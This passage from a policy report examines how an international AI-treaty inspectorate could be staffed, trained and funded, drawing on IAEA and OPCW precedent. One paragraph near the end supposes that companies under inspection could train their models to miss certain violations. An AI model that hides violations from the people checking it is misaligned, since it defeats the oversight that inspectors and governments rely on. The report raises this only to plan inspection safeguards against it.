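Governments have been reluctant to pay more for either organisation. The IAEA's members rejected a 3.8% increase to cover rising prices, so its 2026 budget is the same as in 2025. Its verification work needs another €51.3 million in 2026 that the regular budget doesn't cover. In *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026), the director general's chief of cabinet complains that inspectors are now expected to fly ten hours in economy class and then go straight to a nuclear facility.

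The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the regular budget pays for inspections, while better methods and equipment depend heavily on voluntary contributions. This arrangement would work badly for an AI inspectorate, which would have to revise its methods every year or two. The IAEA is also exploring a fund that could accept money from private companies, but an AI inspectorate's richest potential donors would be the companies it inspects.

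### Whose inspectors they would be

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to study who did the checking under past agreements. The database describes 99 verification arrangements from treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two parties, the parties inspected each other. When more countries took part, they inspected each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty did the work in 26%, and an existing organisation did it in 21%.

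International bodies handled 9 of the 13 arrangements for *challenge inspections*, which follow an accusation of cheating, but only 21% of all arrangements. Thirteen is a small number, and the database records what governments agreed to, not how well the inspections worked.

The precedents suggest that an agreement between the United States and China would use two national inspectorates. Each would visit only the other country's sites, so the total number of ordinary inspectors need not differ much from that of a single inspectorate. But each government would want its own chip laboratory and its own staff who can read training code, which would double the demand for the scarcest skills. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee AI labs directly in the near term, while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international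 organisation modelled on the OPCW.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. A hundred such inspections a year, at 40 person-days each, would require 20 more inspectors, who would have to be available at short notice.

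### Paying the specialists

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced models may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They give no source for either range, but the lower one is plausible because the OPCW's 2026 job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)* lists estimated pay of $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year.

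Few members of the inspectorate would need the higher salary. With some guesses about how often puzzles arise, 40 specialists might be enough:

- 12 to examine odd finds from site visits, if one visit in five produces one and each takes ten days to resolve
- 10 to investigate mismatches in recomputation, as in the earlier example of five unexplained alarms a day
- 12 to review 20 large training runs a year, at 120 days each, slightly less than METR's team spent on its assessment of Anthropic's research speed
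- 6 to keep attacking the equipment

At $1 million each, these 40 people would cost $40 million a year, compared with about $25 million for all 240 ordinary inspectors. That is a lot for an organisation the size of the OPCW, but less than the $60 million Cankaya would ideally spend on monitoring a single fleet of 200,000 chips. Unequal pay within the organisation would probably be a bigger obstacle than the total cost. An international body with public pay scales would have to pay a few of its staff several times as much as its director, and governments that object to business-class flights may also object to these salaries.

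An inspectorate also needs to retain experienced staff. The OPCW limits most careers there to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses experience as a result. In AI, however, someone who last trained a large model seven years ago would know little about current methods, so the specialists who judge training runs should probably change every three years or so. Ordinary inspectors could stay for decades.

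### Where to find them

A standing team of 40 specialists supporting 240 generalists has the advantage that the specialists work for nobody else. But a specialist who expects to apply to a company in a year has a reason not to annoy it. The inspectorate could forbid specialists from taking such jobs for a year after they leave and pay them during that year. With three-year terms, this would raise the team's cost from $40 million to about $53 million per year of work.

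Companies could also lend their engineers, an arrangement known as *secondment*. If the company keeps paying the salary, the inspectorate pays almost nothing for an engineer with a million-dollar salary. However, the company chooses whom to send, can call them back, and eventually gets back an employee who has seen its competitors' secrets. Barring secondees from inspecting their own employer and its competitors would exclude them from most of the important sites. They would be more useful for writing practice cases, teaching courses and explaining what a normal training log looks like, because none of this requires access to another company's records.

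Countries could share a roster of experts who keep their ordinary jobs and help with difficult cases. A hundred experts working 20 days a year at $3,000 a day would cost $6 million and do the work of ten full-time specialists. A roster suits rare skills, such as chip analysis, that the inspectorate doesn't need every day. But an employer might refuse to release someone in the middle of a project, and a government might nominate an intelligence officer.

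The IAEA already shares laboratory work in a similar way, sending samples to a network that includes 26 laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, with members in the United States, China and Russia. It also has the laboratories analyse comparison samples to see whether their results agree. An AI inspectorate could send identical network taps to American and Chinese laboratories and secretly sabotage one of the taps. A laboratory that failed to report the altered tap would be either less capable than it claimed or dishonest.

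Contractors are best for one-time work. If four technicians spent ten days fitting taps at each of 300 sites, at $1,000 per person per day, the job would cost $12 million. The contractors probably also work for the data centers' owners and won't want to upset them, so the inspectorate should ask the contractors for their client lists and have its own technicians test a sample of the taps.

The IAEA uses outside experts sparingly. It budgets €4.8 million for consultants and experts in 2026, or 1% of its operational budget, compared with €324.1 million for salaries and benefits. According to an IAEA staffing report, its members asked it to consider geographical balance when hiring consultants and to keep reporting the consultants' nationalities.

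### Eight weeks for an inspector

New IAEA inspectors take a six-month course with ten modules. Eleven people completed the course and three full inspection exercises between July 2024 and June 2025, and another 11 began in March 2025. At one class of 11 every six months, training 240 inspectors would take 11 years. To train them all in one year, the inspectorate would need to run 11 classes at a time. If each inspector left after seven years, it would need at least three classes a year to replace them.

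Data-center inspectors don't have to learn to measure radiation, so their course could be shorter. It might look like this:

| Weeks | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Inspectors' legal rights, electrical safety, protecting secrets |
| 2 | Recognising AI chips, servers and network equipment |
| 3 | Declarations, shipping records and random sampling |
| 4 | Floor plans, power meters, seals and cameras |
| 5 | Interviews and written reports |
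| 6–8 | Mock inspections of a working data center with hidden servers and false records |

Technicians could take another three months to learn how to install and test network taps, trace optical fiber and maintain the evaluation cluster. Neither course would teach anyone to judge a training run, which takes years of practice.

Eight weeks of training for 240 people takes 9,600 working days, a fifth of a year's inspection work. The mock inspections would also need a realistic site. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA ran 78 courses for its staff and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities in member countries. A government or company that lends a data center for these exercises will learn which tricks the inspectors recognise. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by changing hosts and teaching its most sensitive methods at a small site of its own.

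### What AI tools could take over

AI tools can already do some of the tedious work. IAEA inspectors review many camera images for signs that someone has moved nuclear material, and deep-learning software now does part of this job. The agency has authorised the software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and says it substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on reviews. An AI inspectorate could use similar software on its own cameras, and language models to match declarations and translate records. Models have also come close to professional standards in estimating the size of data centers from satellite images. In all of these tasks, a person can check a sample of the answers fairly quickly.

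Models are much less reliable at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety project proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

Choosing a promising project and deciding whether a developer has an honest reason for a strange piece of training code are different tasks, but both depend on research experience that nobody has turned into a checklist. If the error rates for choosing projects also applied to the 240 unusual finds a year in the specialist estimate, a model would misjudge 96 of them and a person would misjudge 55. The human error rate is high enough that important cases should go to more than one expert.

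Inspectors would also have to test the software. They could mix 299 invented violations into the real records, and if the software found them all, they could be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of violations like those. It might still miss kinds of violation that nobody had thought to include, so specialists would have to keep inventing new ones. Good software would therefore move some of their time from reading records to writing tests. Ordinary staff also need to understand the software's limits. The IAEA lists its staff's knowledge of AI and other information technology among the 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside support.

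The conflict of interest is worse for AI tools than for human experts, because the companies under inspection make many of the best models and could train them to miss certain violations. Sending confidential records to such a company's servers would be even less acceptable, so the model would have to run offline, as the IAEA's own chatbot does. The inspectorate could use one American and one Chinese model and investigate anything either one flags. If each independently misses 20% of violations, both miss only 4%, but if each also wrongly flags 5% of honest records, together they flag almost 10%. Models trained on similar data will probably make some of the same mistakes, so together they would miss more than 4% of violations.

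### Countries without a frontier AI company

Most countries have no company that trains the most advanced models, but they may have data centers, ports and resellers that smugglers could use. Their governments could staff a large share of the verification work now. Britain's office for the chemical weapons treaty, the UK National Authority, collects information from about 350 organisations a year and works closely with the OPCW, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A similar office for AI could collect chip declarations, follow up on late ones and escort foreign inspectors.

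Under the earlier assumptions, a country inspecting its own ten large sites four times a year would need eight inspectors. Four people to check declarations, three customs analysts and five data-center technicians would bring the office's staff to 20. Customs services, audit firms and telephone companies in most countries already employ suitable people.

The country would have to borrow a chip laboratory, experts who can judge a large training run, and people who can design taps or attack them. It would probably also depend on a larger country for intelligence about hidden sites. Borrowing three specialists for eight weeks to examine one suspicious training run would cost about $460,000 if each earns $1 million a year. The lender might use the case to learn about a foreign company, so the country should try to get a second opinion from a rival lender.

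In return, smaller countries could provide citizens to serve as guards, auditors or operators of the third party's machines in an evaluation cluster. Both superpowers might accept them because their countries have no leading AI company to protect.

The IAEA's experience shows how an international body could train staff. In the year to June 2025, it taught more than 358 experts from 147 countries to run their national systems of nuclear records. It also runs a nine-month traineeship for young professionals, which in 2024 had eight participants from countries including Jordan, Rwanda and the Philippines. For countries that need more help, such as Ghana and Bangladesh, it reviews regulations, runs national courses and stages mock inspections.

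If an AI treaty excused countries with few chips from most of this work, smugglers would know to send their chips there. The IAEA once made a similar exception for countries with little nuclear material, and 13 of them still have the original version of that agreement. It suspends both their duty to submit a first inventory and the IAEA's right to inspect, so the agency can no longer reach a conclusion about whether they comply.
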